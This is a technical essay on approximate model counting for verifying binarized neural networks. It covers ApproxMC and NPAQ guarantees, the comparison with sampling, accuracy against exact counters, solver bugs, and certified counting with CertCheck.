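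For most networks, the solver can't find violations in one step and has to guess. Wrong guesses are still useful, as the toy network f from the start shows. To find an input with output 1, the solver sets all five hidden neurons to 1. Suppose it then guesses x3 = 0. The neuron v1 is 1 only if at least two of the three inputs are 1, so x1 and x2 must both be 1. But v5 is 1 only if at least one of ¬x1, ¬x2 and x3 is 1, and all three are now 0. So x3 must be 1 in every solution, and the solver records this as a new clause.

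That one failed guess rules out four of the eight inputs, while a random run that finds no violation rules out only the input it tried. In a network with 100 input bits, a learned clause that contains ten of those bits rules out 2^90 inputs.

### When the search is hard

Rare violations no longer require more runs, but the solver may take a long time to find them, because all known SAT algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

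It is easy to describe a network that defeats the solver. Neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a large enough network can multiply. A network with 2,048 input bits could treat them as two 1,024-bit numbers and violate the property exactly when their product equals a fixed number. If that number is the product of two different 1,024-bit primes, there are exactly two violations, one for each order of the factors. ApproxMC would return the exact count of 2, but only after its solver had factored the number. The security of widely used encryption depends on the belief that nobody can factor such numbers.

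On such a network, the counter runs until somebody stops it and produces no estimate, so the guarantee does not fail. Sampling would quickly produce an estimate of 0, which is not within a factor of 2 of the true count.

Counting also takes longer than deciding in benchmarks. Yang and colleagues ran their solver on the 960 robustness formulas from NPAQ, and it determined whether a violation exists within 75 seconds for each one. Their counter, which uses the same solver, finished only 868 within 5,000 seconds. The older ApproxMC, working on formulas in clause form, finished 770. Much of the difference between deciding and counting comes from the number of solver calls and the added XOR constraints, so it doesn't measure how much rarity slows counting. Fewer violations mean fewer constraints (14 instead of 84 in the table above), but they can also make each violation take longer to find. Which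 effect is stronger depends on the formula.

### The NP = RP remark

Baluta and colleagues remark that, unless NP = RP, no scheme, including those based on Monte Carlo sampling, can provide this guarantee for BNNs in time polynomial in the size of the network, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

RP is the class of yes/no questions for which some fast randomized program always outputs no when the correct answer is no, and outputs yes at least half of the time when the correct answer is yes. Every question in RP is also in NP. Most researchers doubt that every question in NP is in RP, because satisfiability would then have a fast randomized algorithm.

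The argument starts from the translation that proves counting #P-hard, which turns any CNF formula into a BNN with exactly as many violations as the formula has solutions. Suppose somebody had a fast scheme with the (ε, δ) guarantee. For a formula with 100 variables, one could proceed as follows:

1. Fix x1 to true, translate the remaining formula into a BNN and run the scheme with δ = 0.001.
2. If the estimate is above zero, keep x1 true. Otherwise set it to false.
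3. Do the same for x2, x3 and so on, keeping all earlier choices.
4. After the last variable, substitute the values into the original formula and output yes only if they satisfy it.

An estimate within tolerance is 0 exactly when the true count is 0. With probability at least 90%, all 100 estimates are within tolerance, and the procedure then finds a solution if one exists. If the formula has no solution, the check in step 4 always fails, so the procedure never outputs yes. Satisfiability would then be in RP, and so would every other problem in NP.

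This argument uses only the difference between a count of 0 and a count of 1, so the scheme's accuracy on large counts doesn't matter. A scheme with a tolerance factor of a million would have the same consequence.

The 0.6/p bound is proven, but it applies only to testers who treat the network as a black box. This remark also covers programs that read the network's weights, but it relies on an unproven assumption about NP.

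ApproxMC has the guarantee without contradicting the remark because it doesn't run in polynomial time. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the number of solver calls as growing only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but each call can require solving an instance of an NP-hard problem. If SAT had a polynomial-time solver, ApproxMC would run in polynomial time too. P would then equal NP, and since RP lies between the two, NP would equal RP.

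### A count of zero

A relative error bound requires the estimate to be zero exactly when the true count is zero. This makes the guarantee computationally demanding, and it also makes a reported zero informative. When ApproxMC returns 0, it normally does so after its first solver call, before making any random choices. Such a zero does not depend on ε or δ, and it proves that no violation exists if the solver and the encoding are correct.

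A reported zero can in principle also come from the random rounds, if at least five of the nine end with an empty cell. The two cases are easy to tell apart in the log, because the program starts the random rounds only after it has found 73 violations.

Of the 960 robustness formulas in the benchmark, 125 (13%) are UNSAT, so their violation count is exactly zero. A tester who samples inputs from one of these regions and finds no violations can only give an upper limit on the violation fraction, unless they run the network on every input in the region.

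### How rare the violations were in practice

Baluta and colleagues write in the NPAQ paper that they did not use random sampling because it gives sound estimates only for sufficiently probable events, and that rare events arise in security applications. Their own experiments contain few rare events. The table lists the fractions they report and, for each, the number of random inputs that would give the same guarantee.

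| Experiment | Reported fractions | Random inputs needed (35/p) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average over 30 images | 10.25% to 38.70% | 341 down to 90 |
| Trojan attacks | 0.15% to 70.31% | 23,333 down to 50 |
| Fairness, changed predictions | 2.07% to 21.93%, and one 0.00% | 1,691 down to 160 |

Running a network with at most 51,410 parameters on 23,333 inputs takes well under a second on ordinary hardware. NPAQ finished 83.3% of the trojan and fairness formulas within 12 hours and 94.8% within 24.

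The robustness figures are averages, and the fraction for a single image can be much smaller. This hardly matters, because the regions are small enough that a tester can run the network on every image in them and get an exact count. The largest region, for five flips, has 75,287,520 images. Running the largest network on all of them takes fewer than 4 trillion additions, which a graphics card can do in seconds or minutes. NPAQ ran out of time after 24 hours on 31 formulas, 26 of which were robustness formulas.

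The 0.00% in the fairness experiments is the only entry that might be hard to estimate by sampling. It is how often changing "Married" to "Divorced" moves the prediction in one of the two directions, in the network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. Because the entry is rounded, the true fraction could be anything below about 0.005%. Estimating it to within a factor of 1.8 would take at least 700,000 random records, far more if the fraction is much smaller, and no practical number would be enough if it is exactly zero.

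Baluta and colleagues also report that the fraction of inputs counted does not significantly affect NPAQ's running time. This agrees with the theory, since the final cell has the same size for every large count. But almost all the fractions in their data lie between 0.1% and 90%, so the data don't show whether the time stays flat down to 2^-50. Network depth mattered more. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 came from the network with three hidden layers.

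If a count takes 12 hours and the network can process a million inputs per second, sampling can test 4.3 × 10^10 inputs in the same time. That is enough to estimate the fraction of violations, p, to within a factor of 1.8 whenever p is above about 8 × 10^-10. The counter is faster only when there is less than roughly one violation in a billion inputs. The smallest non-zero fraction in the trojan experiments is almost two million times larger than that.

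A tester can therefore begin with sampling. If a billion random inputs contain 35 or more violations, the measured fraction is within a factor of 1.8 of the true one with probability well above 99%. If they contain fewer, the tester can run the counter. Choosing the method this way adds less than 1% to the overall chance that the estimate falls outside that factor.

### A case in which the violations would be rare

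The fraction of violating inputs could be tiny when someone has tampered with a network using an unknown trigger. In NPAQ's trojan experiments, the analyst knows the trigger, which fixes four of the 100 pixels, and counts only among the 2^96 images that carry it. Someone who checks a delivered network against a trusted original doesn't know which trigger to look for. NPAQ's definition of a property covers this case because it allows conditions on several networks at once. Baluta and colleagues give the example of counting the inputs on which two networks produce different outputs. That count is 1 for the toy networks f and f2, which differ only on 011.

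Suppose the tampered network differs from the original only on images that carry a pattern of 40 particular pixels. The two networks then differ on at most 2^60 of the 2^100 images, a fraction of at most 2^-40. Estimating this fraction by sampling would need at least 3.8 × 10^13 runs, which takes more than a year at a million runs per second. A billion random images would most likely show no difference, because the chance that any of them carries the pattern is below 0.1%.

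If two networks differ on 2^60 inputs, the counter adds about 54 XOR constraints per round and finds the usual few dozen solutions per cell. But the formula has to contain both networks, which doubles its size, and NPAQ already had trouble with its largest single networks. Comparing two networks is also known to produce hard formulas, because the solver may have to prove that they agree on almost all inputs. If the counter finished, the relative guarantee would make the result meaningful.

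### Replies from the sampling side

One reply is that users rarely need a relative guarantee. PROVERO, a tool from Baluta and colleagues' 2020 paper on deep networks, returns only "yes" or "no" for a threshold θ that the user chooses. It returns "yes" if the violation fraction is at most θ and "no" if the fraction is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 - δ. There is no guarantee for fractions between θ and θ + η. The tool only needs to run the network on independent random inputs, so it works for any architecture and does not require a formula.

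PROVERO saves runs by first testing wide intervals on either side of the threshold θ and narrowing them only if the results are unclear. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, estimating the fraction directly with Chernoff bounds that work for any p would take more than 55 million runs. If the true fraction is 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 runs to return "no". If no violation turns up, its first test justifies a "yes" after about 150 runs. To keep the overall error below δ, it divides δ by the largest number of tests it might make. When the fraction is very close to θ, it needs about as many runs as direct estimation.

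These savings make it possible to analyze much larger networks. Baluta and colleagues applied PROVERO to image classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The largest network analyzed with NPAQ has 400 hidden neurons.

The drawback is the additive margin. In the experiments, both θ and η were 0.001, so a "yes" is good evidence that the fraction is at most 0.2%. For a network with 100 input bits, that allows up to 2.5 × 10^27 violations. Both the network with the 40-pixel trigger and a network with no violations would pass.

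Baluta and colleagues argue that the larger fractions are informative in their own right. For each test image, they found the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still certifies a density of misclassified inputs below 0.001 and compared it with the smallest perturbation that standard attacks need. The two are strongly correlated, with a coefficient for one of the attacks of 0.96 on a large convolutional network for handwritten digits and 0.72 on an image classifier called DenseNet121. They also point to randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies an image by a majority vote over many noisy copies of it. The vote depends on how often the network errs near the image, so a few isolated errors make no difference. The correlation was measured on ordinary networks, though, and may not hold for a network in which someone has deliberately hidden a rare failure.

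Another approach is to sample from a smaller set in which the violations are not rare. This works well for formulas in disjunctive normal form. University of Washington's *Lecture 4* explains that drawing random assignments to n variables takes on the order of 2^n/(ε²N) samples for a formula with N solutions, which is exponentially many when N is exponentially smaller than 2^n. The method of Karp, Luby and Madras avoids this by drawing only solutions of individual terms. It picks a term with probability proportional to its number of solutions, then picks a random assignment that satisfies it. It counts the draw only if the assignment satisfies no earlier term, so that each solution is counted for only one term. With m terms, at least one draw in m counts on average, however rare the solutions are among all assignments.

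This does not conflict with the NP = RP remark, because it is easy to check whether a DNF formula has a solution. For a BNN, nobody has such a list of simple pieces that together contain every violation, except in special cases like the known trigger.

Multilevel splitting tries to reach the small set in stages. The tester needs a measure of how close an input is to violating the property, such as the gap between the network's score for the correct label and the next best label. The tester first estimates what fraction of inputs is somewhat close, then what fraction of those is closer still, and so on, and multiplies these fractions. A fraction of 2^-50 is the product of ten factors of 1/32. With 2,000 independent random inputs at each stage, or 20,000 in all, the product would be within a factor of 1.8 of the true fraction more than 80% of the time.

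Independent random inputs are hard to get at the later stages. The tester makes many small random changes to the inputs that passed the previous stage, and nobody can generally tell how many changes are enough. If the violations lie in several separate regions, the process may miss some and return an estimate that is far too low. Webb and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for neural networks in 2019, and Baluta and colleagues object that it has no provable error bounds.

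On the network with the 50-bit neuron, splitting with a score based on the output needs as many runs as plain sampling. Every input that lacks the full pattern produces the same output and therefore the same score, however close it is to the pattern, so there are no intermediate stages. A tester who looked inside the network could instead use the number of ones among the 50 bits as the score, and splitting would then work well. But a fast procedure that found a suitable score for every network would amount to the polynomial-time scheme that cannot exist unless NP = RP.

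## How accurate the counts have been in practice

The guarantee limits how often an estimate may fall outside the tolerance, but it doesn't show how far off estimates usually are. Measuring the error requires the true count, which is unknown for most queries that need an approximate counter. The evidence therefore comes from repeated runs at stricter settings and from formulas that an exact method can also handle.

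### Three fairness formulas at seven settings

Baluta and colleagues tested how ε and δ affect NPAQ on three formulas from their fairness experiments. Each formula's count is the number of records for which changing one sensitive attribute moves the predicted income from low to high, in a network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. They lowered ε and then δ, with a limit of 24 hours per run. The table gives the natural logarithm of each count, so a difference of 0.10 means the counts differ by a factor of about 1.105.

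| ε | δ | Marital status | Hours | Race | Hours | Gender | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 39.13 | 0.34 | 40.73 | 0.27 | 41.91 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 39.09 | 0.80 | 40.65 | 0.42 | 41.88 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 39.08 | 1.35 | 40.64 | 0.68 | 41.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 39.10 | 8.79 | 40.68 | 3.10 | 41.82 | 3.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 39.07 | 15.74 | 40.67 | 5.80 | 41.81 | 6.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 39.07 | 22.48 | 40.67 | 8.21 | 41.81 | 8.22 |
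| 0.1 | 0.01 | timeout | over 24 | 40.68 | 14.68 | 41.81 | 15.48 |

The largest difference between estimates for the same formula is 0.10, for gender. The highest gender estimate is therefore about 10% above the lowest, far less than the 80% that the default tolerance allows.

Lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 made the count take 26 times as long for marital status, 11 times for race and 12 times for gender. These ratios average about 16, the factor given in the paper's text. The marital status run that timed out would have needed about 42 hours if lowering δ had slowed it as much as it slowed the other two.

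Baluta and colleagues conclude that a smaller ε did not make these counts much more precise, and a rough calculation explains why. At the default ε = 0.8, a typical cell holds between 36 and 72 solutions, so its size has a standard deviation of 12% to 17% of the average. Taking the median of nine rounds reduces this to about 5% to 7%, if cell sizes roughly follow a bell curve. At ε = 0.1 the cells are 18 times larger, and the same calculation gives 1% to 2%. The stricter setting could therefore reduce the typical error by only a few percentage points.

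The strict runs also bound the error of the default ones. For gender, the estimate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 is within a factor of 1.1 of the true count with probability at least 99%. The default estimate is about 1.105 times as large, so with the same probability it is at most about 23% too high, allowing for rounding in the table. The same reasoning gives at most 17% for race.

### Agreement between runs

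Several runs of one program on one formula can agree and all be wrong, because they share the encoding and the solver. If the encoding gave every input two satisfying assignments and the counter counted both, every estimate in the table would be about twice the true count, and the seven settings would agree as well as they do now. Their agreement would be even weaker evidence of accuracy if the runs also shared a seed.

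An exact counter that uses a different algorithm can expose faults in the approximate counter and its solver, as well as errors caused by an unlucky choice of random constraints. If it reads the same formula, it cannot detect that the formula describes the wrong set of inputs. A method that starts from the network itself, such as running it on every input in the region, can detect this error too.

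### Comparisons with exact counters

When Chakraborty and colleagues introduced ApproxMC, they compared its estimates with counts from the exact counter Cachet. Cachet finished 95 of their benchmark formulas, and ApproxMC's estimates for all 95 were within the tolerance of ε = 0.75. The relative error, measured over all 95 together, was 0.033. They suggest trying Cachet first with a short time limit, since an exact count is better when available.

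*Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014) reports a harder test, with a requested confidence of only 0.6. The observed error was 0.16, far below the permitted 0.75, and it fell as the confidence and running time rose. According to the thesis, this suggests that the theoretical analysis is conservative. Meel later found a smaller average error of 0.021 for ApproxMC2.

Yang and Meel compared their rounding version with the exact counter Ganak and found an average error of 0.1 at ε = 0.8. Four estimates were slightly above the permitted range, although δ was 0.001. A software fault is a more likely cause than bad luck. Even if they had compared all 1,890 of their benchmarks, the guarantee would allow fewer than two misses on average, and real miss rates are usually far below δ.

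These benchmarks come from many sources, and few of them describe neural networks.

### Exact counts for binarized networks

In a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, Ganak also ran on the 960 formulas from NPAQ's robustness experiments and finished 424 within the time limit, far fewer than the approximate counters did. The study reports running times and the number of formulas finished, but not whether the counts agree, so it gives no measurement of error.

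No region holds more than about 7.5 × 10^7 images, so anyone with the networks could check all 960 formulas without a counter by running the networks on every image. That would take about 9.5 billion runs, or less than three hours at a million runs per second.

*BDD4BNN* (2021) describes an exact counting tool and compares it with NPAQ. The tool turns a BNN into a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one input bit at each node. It can then count the inputs with a given label in time proportional to the diagram's size, but building the diagram is the hard part. With no restriction on the inputs, the tool took about three hours for a network with 36 input bits and ran out of time at 64. For images within a few bit flips of a test image, it was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ.

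The comparison used four networks, ten test images and regions of two, three and four flips, for a total of 120 queries. NPAQ ran at its default settings and finished 115 of them. The table shows the average number of misclassified images in each region. It leaves out the last network's larger regions, where every query that NPAQ finished had a count of zero.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Flips | NPAQ | Exact | Exact / NPAQ |
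|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 875 | 1,806 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 3 | 39,587 | 65,054 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 4 | 1,023,798 | 1,501,691 | 1.47 |
| 50, 20 | 2 | 1,601 | 2,261 | 1.41 |
| 50, 20 | 3 | 66,562 | 64,372 | 0.97 |
| 50, 20 | 4 | 1,636,070 | 1,829,103 | 1.12 |
| 100, 50 | 2 | 1,214 | 1,406 | 1.16 |
| 100, 50 | 3 | 51,464 | 42,901 | 0.83 |
| 100, 50 | 4 | 1,316,181 | 3,968,609 | 3.02 |
| 30, 50, 50, 50 | 2 | 12,083 | 28,736 | 2.38 |

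Of NPAQ's 115 estimates, 89 were within the tolerance, 19 were too high and 7 were too low. The success rate was 77%, slightly below the guaranteed 80%.

The guarantee allows 23 misses on average in 115 queries, so 26 misses alone would not contradict it. But *BDD4BNN* also lists, for each network and image, the largest number of flips that never changes the label to a wrong one. According to this list, 36 of the queries have a true count of zero. ApproxMC settles such a query with one UNSAT answer and no random choices, so it should get all 36 right. The 26 misses would then be among the other 79 queries, a miss rate of 33%. If each of those 79 runs missed independently with probability 0.2, the chance of 26 or more misses would be less than 1%.

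The cause is therefore probably something other than unlucky constraints, but the comparison alone doesn't show what. NPAQ or its solver may have had a fault, or the two tools may have counted different sets. *BDD4BNN* counts images that do not get the correct label, so a tool that counted changes from the network's own answer would disagree with it on any test image that the network already gets wrong.

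The exact counts may also be wrong. For the network with 100 and 50 hidden neurons, the table implies that 97% of the images within four flips are misclassified. But according to the list of safe distances, this share is 3% or less for four of the ten test images. If so, the average over the nine images in that table row is at most about 68%, so at least one of the two results is wrong. Each region in this row has only 4,087,976 images, so running the network on all of them would give the correct counts.

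Until somebody does this, it is unsafe to assume that NPAQ's robustness counts are accurate to within a few percent. The earlier argument that the hardened network's 942 misclassified images are "almost certainly" more than the plain network's 561 relied on that assumption.

### Why the bound is so much larger than the usual error

The proof shows that a single round misses with probability at most 0.36, but several of its steps are loose. In the run with 2^50 violations, for example, the largest term in the bound is 0.158. It limits the chance that the cell left by 45 constraints is too far from its average size. If cell sizes were normally distributed, that chance would be about 0.012.

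Even when this happens, the round usually doesn't miss, because most rounds stop at 44 constraints and never use the cell at 45. The proof adds up the probabilities of all four bad events, whether or not they affect the estimate. If the cell counts follow a bell curve, almost the only way to miss is to stop at 44 with fewer than 36 violations, which happens in about one round in 5,000. The proof's bound for this network is 0.28, more than a thousand times higher.

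Combining the rounds adds more slack, because the standard calculation ignores that misses in opposite directions can cancel, as Yang and Meel noticed. If the 0.36 were split evenly between the two directions, nine rounds would give a bound of 2.5% instead of 18.9%.

The bell curve can't simply replace Chebyshev's inequality, because the cell counts for some sets of violations don't follow it. For example, the network from the previous section violates its property exactly when its first 50 input bits are all 1, so each XOR constraint becomes a linear equation in the other 50. The first 44 equations are independent with probability about 98.4%. When they are, the cell holds exactly 64 violations and the round returns exactly 2^50.

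Otherwise, at least one equation follows from the others or contradicts them. A contradiction empties the cell, so the round returns 0. A redundant equation removes no solutions, so the round needs another constraint and typically returns 2^51, which is outside the tolerance. A round therefore misses about 1.6% of the time, about 80 times as often as the bell curve predicts.

In both cases, the cell size after 44 constraints has mean 64 and variance 64. Chebyshev's inequality uses only these two numbers, so its bound must hold for both kinds of set. Proving a much smaller chance of a miss would require knowing how the violations are arranged, and a user who knew that might be able to compute the count directly.

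### From a benchmark to a new network

A small average error on a benchmark is evidence about formulas like those in the benchmark. The benchmark formulas are not a random sample of those the user cares about, because researchers chose the benchmarks and the subset used includes only formulas that an exact counter finished. If they were a random sample, 95 out of 95 estimates within tolerance would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3%. Ganak's 424 robustness formulas went through the same selection. People need approximate counters for the formulas that exact counters can't finish, and the violations in those formulas may be arranged differently.

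An average error of 0.021 is also possible when one estimate in a hundred is off by a factor of 2. The average is therefore of limited use to someone who needs an accurate estimate for one particular network. Experience with ordinary networks is even less relevant if someone built the network to mislead the counter.

Whatever their cause, the discrepancies in the *BDD4BNN* comparison were larger than the few percent that results on general benchmarks suggested.

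The (ε, δ) guarantee holds whether or not a new formula resembles the old ones. A user who wants a count within 5% for a new network can run the network on every input if the region is small, or set ε to 0.05. At that setting, the counter has to find about 63 times as many violations in each cell as at the default.

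## What the guarantee assumes about the solver and the encoding

The proof of the (ε, δ) guarantee assumes that the SAT solver is always correct. It also takes the formula as given, so N is the number of solutions of the formula the counter receives, even if that formula misrepresents the network. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover bugs in the solver or errors in translating the network into the formula.

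### A wrong UNSAT answer lowers the count

A program can check a SAT answer by substituting the returned assignment into the formula. An UNSAT answer means that no remaining assignment satisfies the formula, so the counter must either rely on the solver being correct or require a proof.

The counter relies on UNSAT answers to decide that a list of violations is complete. If the solver returns UNSAT while violations remain, the list ends early. Every violation on it is real, but others are missing, so the count for that cell is too low. For the network with 100 input bits and 2^50 violations, the damage depends on when the error occurs:

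| When the solver wrongly returns UNSAT | What the counter does | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| On the very first call | Stops and reports that there are no violations | 0 |
| In step 2, after 30 violations | Stops and reports an exact count | 30 |
| In a round's search, with 16 constraints | Takes a cell of about 2^34 violations for a small one | At most 72 × 2^16, about 240 million times too low |
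| In a round's final count, after 20 of 64 violations | Multiplies 20 by 2^44 | 3.2 times too low |

An undercount of violations makes the network look safer than it is and can lead a user to accept a network that should fail. If the user counts safe inputs instead, an undercount makes the network look less safe than it is.

δ does not cover this. It bounds the probability of drawing unlucky constraints, on the assumption that the solver then lists each cell correctly. Suppose a faulty solver overlooks every violation with x1 = 1, and half of the violations have x1 = 1. Each cell then appears to hold about half as many violations as it does, and the estimates cluster around N/2, which is outside the default tolerance. With 117 rounds instead of nine, the median would settle even more firmly on N/2. A smaller ε would only give a more precise value of the wrong number, and a new seed would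 give roughly the same result.

Extra rounds do help against random errors. If each round had an independent one-in-ten chance of being spoiled and all unspoiled rounds were accurate, the median of nine would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But software faults tend to depend on the structure of the formula, which is the same in every round. Step 2 is also never repeated. A false UNSAT there ends the run before the first round, so a reported count of zero depends entirely on one UNSAT answer.

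### Runs that do not finish

A solver can also fail to answer. The 31 of NPAQ's 1,056 formulas that reached the 24-hour limit have no estimate, so the guarantee does not cover them. A counter must not treat a solver timeout as UNSAT, because that would end the list early, as a wrong answer would. An unfinished run can still prove a lower bound on the count, since every violation it has found is real.

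Of the 31 missing results, 26 came from the robustness experiments, five from the trojan experiments and none from the fairness experiments. Of those 26, 21 were at five flips, four at four, one at three and none at two or fewer.

Timeouts make the reported averages uncertain. For the network with three hidden layers, Baluta and colleagues report that an average of 38.70% of images within five flips are misclassified, but NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 test images. If the average covers only the 13 that finished, the average over all 30 could be anywhere from 16.8% to 73.4%, before allowing for the tolerance of each count. The 13 are probably not typical, because they were easy enough to count before the timeout.

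Timeouts also affect the trojan results for this network. For each target label, Baluta and colleagues marked the training snapshot with the highest estimated success rate. For four of the five labels, NPAQ timed out on at least one of the three snapshots, and for label 1 it finished only the last. The marked snapshot is therefore the best of those that NPAQ could count, which may not be the best of the three.

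A run that never finishes can result from a solver bug rather than a hard formula. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* describes an infinite loop in ApproxMC that certain seeds could trigger, which the developers have since fixed. To a user, it would have looked like an ordinary timeout, but a longer time limit would not have helped.

### Faults that certification uncovered

The same project found a more serious bug in CryptoMiniSat, the solver inside ApproxMC. An XOR constraint on ten variables needs 512 clauses if the solver adds no helper variables, so storing XOR constraints in a compact form is preferable. A redesign called BIRD kept both forms in memory so that clauses and XOR constraints could interact. The clause versions often numbered in the hundreds of thousands and slowed the solver, so the developers took them off the watch lists, which the solver uses to find the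 constraints it must re-examine when a variable gets a value. This complicated the code and led to a bug that the developers' usual testing on large numbers of generated formulas could not detect. They found it when they modified the solver to record proofs of its UNSAT answers.

NPAQ used ApproxMC3, the version of the counter built on BIRD. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* does not report whether the bug changed any published count. The bug may have caused some of the disagreements between NPAQ and the exact tool *BDD4BNN*, but a false UNSAT could not explain the 19 estimates that were too high.

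The project also found two problems outside the solver, the biased random bits and the missing condition ε ≤ 1. A user who would accept a larger ε can avoid the second problem by running the counter at ε = 1, since an estimate within a factor of 2 is also within any larger factor.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver while building its certification. The solver handles each neuron directly, tracking how many of the items in its sum are true and how many have no value yet. When a neuron must output 0, the solver rewrites its condition, for example from "fewer than two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1" to "at least two of ¬x1, ¬x2 and ¬x3 are 1". Setting x1 to 0 should then add one to the number of true items, but the code had not updated its records and still treated the items as unnegated.

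In the simplest form of this mistake, the solver sets x1 and x2 to 0, records two false items and concludes that the condition cannot hold, but the inputs 000 and 001 both give the neuron an output of 0. A solver that rejects valid inputs can return UNSAT when violations exist. Yang and colleagues report that ordinary testing had difficulty finding the bug, and that running benchmarks through the certification tools exposed it.

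Such errors are common in this field. Yang and colleagues note that tools in the annual neural network verification competitions have repeatedly returned wrong results.

### A certificate for each run

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* removes most of the need to trust the solver by combining one proof about the algorithm with a separate check of each run.

The proof is written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The proof requires only one thing of the formulas, that adding an XOR constraint leaves exactly the solutions that satisfy it. The theorem therefore also applies to formulas with other kinds of constraints, so Yang and colleagues could reuse it for BNNs.

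The counter and the checker, which is called CertCheck, work from the same trusted random bits. The counter uses any search strategy and optimizations it likes and writes a certificate. For every round, the certificate states m, the number of constraints at which the round stopped, and lists violations. CertCheck builds the same constraints from the random bits and checks three things, here for 100 input bits and ε = 0.8:

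1. m is between 1 and 99.
2. At least 73 different violations satisfy the first m - 1 constraints. The certificate lists them, and the checker substitutes each one into the formula.
3. Fewer than 73 violations satisfy the first m constraints. The certificate lists them all. The checker substitutes each one, adds clauses that forbid them and asks for a proof that no other violation remains.

Only the third check needs an UNSAT proof, and one per round is enough because the cells are nested. If the cell for m - 1 constraints holds at least 73 violations, so does every cell for fewer constraints. The checker therefore doesn't need a record of how the counter searched for m.

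In the first round of the run with 2^50 violations, the solver returns UNSAT at 64, 48 and 44 constraints. Only the answer at 44 needs a proof. If the solver had wrongly returned UNSAT at 16 constraints and the round had stopped there, the counter would need a proof that the few listed violations are the only ones in a cell that contains about 17 billion. No valid proof exists, so the checker would reject the certificate.

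A count in step 2 needs the same kind of evidence. A list of 73 violations suffices to show that the count is large enough for random rounds. An exact count of 72 or fewer, including zero, needs an UNSAT proof.

The paper includes an example with two pigeons and five holes, in which each pigeon must be in at least one hole and no hole may contain both. Each hole can be empty or hold either pigeon, which gives 3^5 = 243 arrangements. Removing those in which a pigeon has no hole leaves 243 - 32 - 32 + 1 = 180. For the first round, the certificate lists 73 solutions that satisfy all but the last constraint and 51 that satisfy all of them, and the checker needs a proof that no 52nd solution satisfies all of them. The certified result is 184, within the range from 100 to 324 that the tolerance allows.

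### What an UNSAT proof looks like

An UNSAT proof is a list of small deductions that ends in a contradiction. Each deduction is easy to check, even if the solver needed hours to find it. Yang and colleagues give an example with four variables and five conditions:

- x1 ∨ ¬x2
- ¬x1 ∨ x3
- an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are 1
- x4 = 0
- the neuron x4 outputs 1 exactly when at least two of x1, ¬x2 and x3 are 1

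Because x4 is 0, at most one of x1, ¬x2 and x3 can be 1. If x3 were 1, x1 would have to be 0 and x2 would have to be 1, which contradicts the first condition. So x3 is 0, and the second condition makes x1 equal to 0. The first condition then makes x2 equal to 0. Since x1, x2 and x3 are all 0, the number of 1s among them is not odd, so the conditions have no solution.

CryptoMiniSat writes its deductions in this style. Another program adds hints that speed up checking, and a third, cake_xlrup, checks each step. Neither the solver nor the program that adds the hints has to be correct, because a wrong step fails the check. The developers proved cake_xlrup correct down to its machine code.

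The proof format must support XOR constraints directly. When the solver had to justify its XOR reasoning with clauses alone, the proofs were on average 30 times as long, and in one case 8,251 times as long. CertCheck verified 1,018 runs within the limits using the direct format, compared with 623 using the best of three older ways of checking UNSAT answers.

### What the checker's theorem bounds

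Let r be the list of random bits, and let f be any procedure that turns r into a certificate. It can be a faulty counter or one that somebody wrote in order to cheat. The theorem in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* states that

Pr[ the checker accepts f(r), and its count is outside the range from N/(1+ε) to (1+ε)·N ] ≤ δ,

where the probability is over r. The theorem assumes that ε is positive, that δ is between 0 and 1, that the list of input variables contains no duplicates, and that the external UNSAT checker accepts only formulas without solutions.

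The guarantee holds for any f because only one count can pass the check once the random bits are chosen. The bits determine every constraint, and therefore the m at which each cell first becomes small enough and the correct number of violations in that cell. Even a dishonest counter cannot get a different count accepted, so any accepted count is the one a perfect solver would have produced from the same bits. It can be outside the tolerance only if those bits are unlucky.

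The second part of the theorem is that if f produces an acceptable certificate for every possible r, the count is within tolerance with probability at least 1 - δ. The first part alone would not show that the checker is useful, because a checker that rejected everything would also satisfy it.

The bound applies to all runs, including rejected ones. Suppose someone runs a counter 1,000 times on one formula with fresh random bits and δ = 0.2. The following outcomes are all consistent with the theorem:

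| Counter | Accepted runs | Accepted runs outside the tolerance | Share of accepted counts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes a valid certificate | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Crashes often, mostly when the count would be right | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Writes a valid certificate only when the count is wrong | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Always writes an invalid certificate | 0 | 0 | no accepted counts |

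In general, if a counter passes the check with probability a, up to a fraction δ/a of its accepted counts can be wrong. The example assumes a formula for which a fifth of all lists of random bits are bad. Real formulas usually have far fewer bad lists, but the theorem alone does not rule out a fraction that high.

A seller could exploit this by discarding certificates with unfavorable counts and requesting new random bits. An auditor should therefore record every request for random bits as well as every accepted certificate, and divide δ by the number of attempts allowed.

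### How many runs can be certified

The 2024 tests used 1,896 formulas from many applications, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 GB of memory. ApproxMC finished 1,211 of them. The version that writes certificates finished 1,202, so recording the evidence adds little overhead. CertCheck verified 1,018 of these certificates, or 84.7%. It ran out of memory on 138 and out of time on 46, and with the final versions of the tools it found no invalid certificates. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting.

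The 84.7% is the share of formulas whose certificates passed, so it can't be used as the acceptance probability a for any one formula. If the checker runs out of memory on a count's certificate, the count still has the ordinary guarantee, which depends on trusting the solver.

Certification also restricts which version of the counter a user can run. The 2024 checker doesn't support rounding or the preprocessing step that finds a smaller set of variables to count over. With both, ApproxMC finishes 1,787 of the 1,896 formulas.

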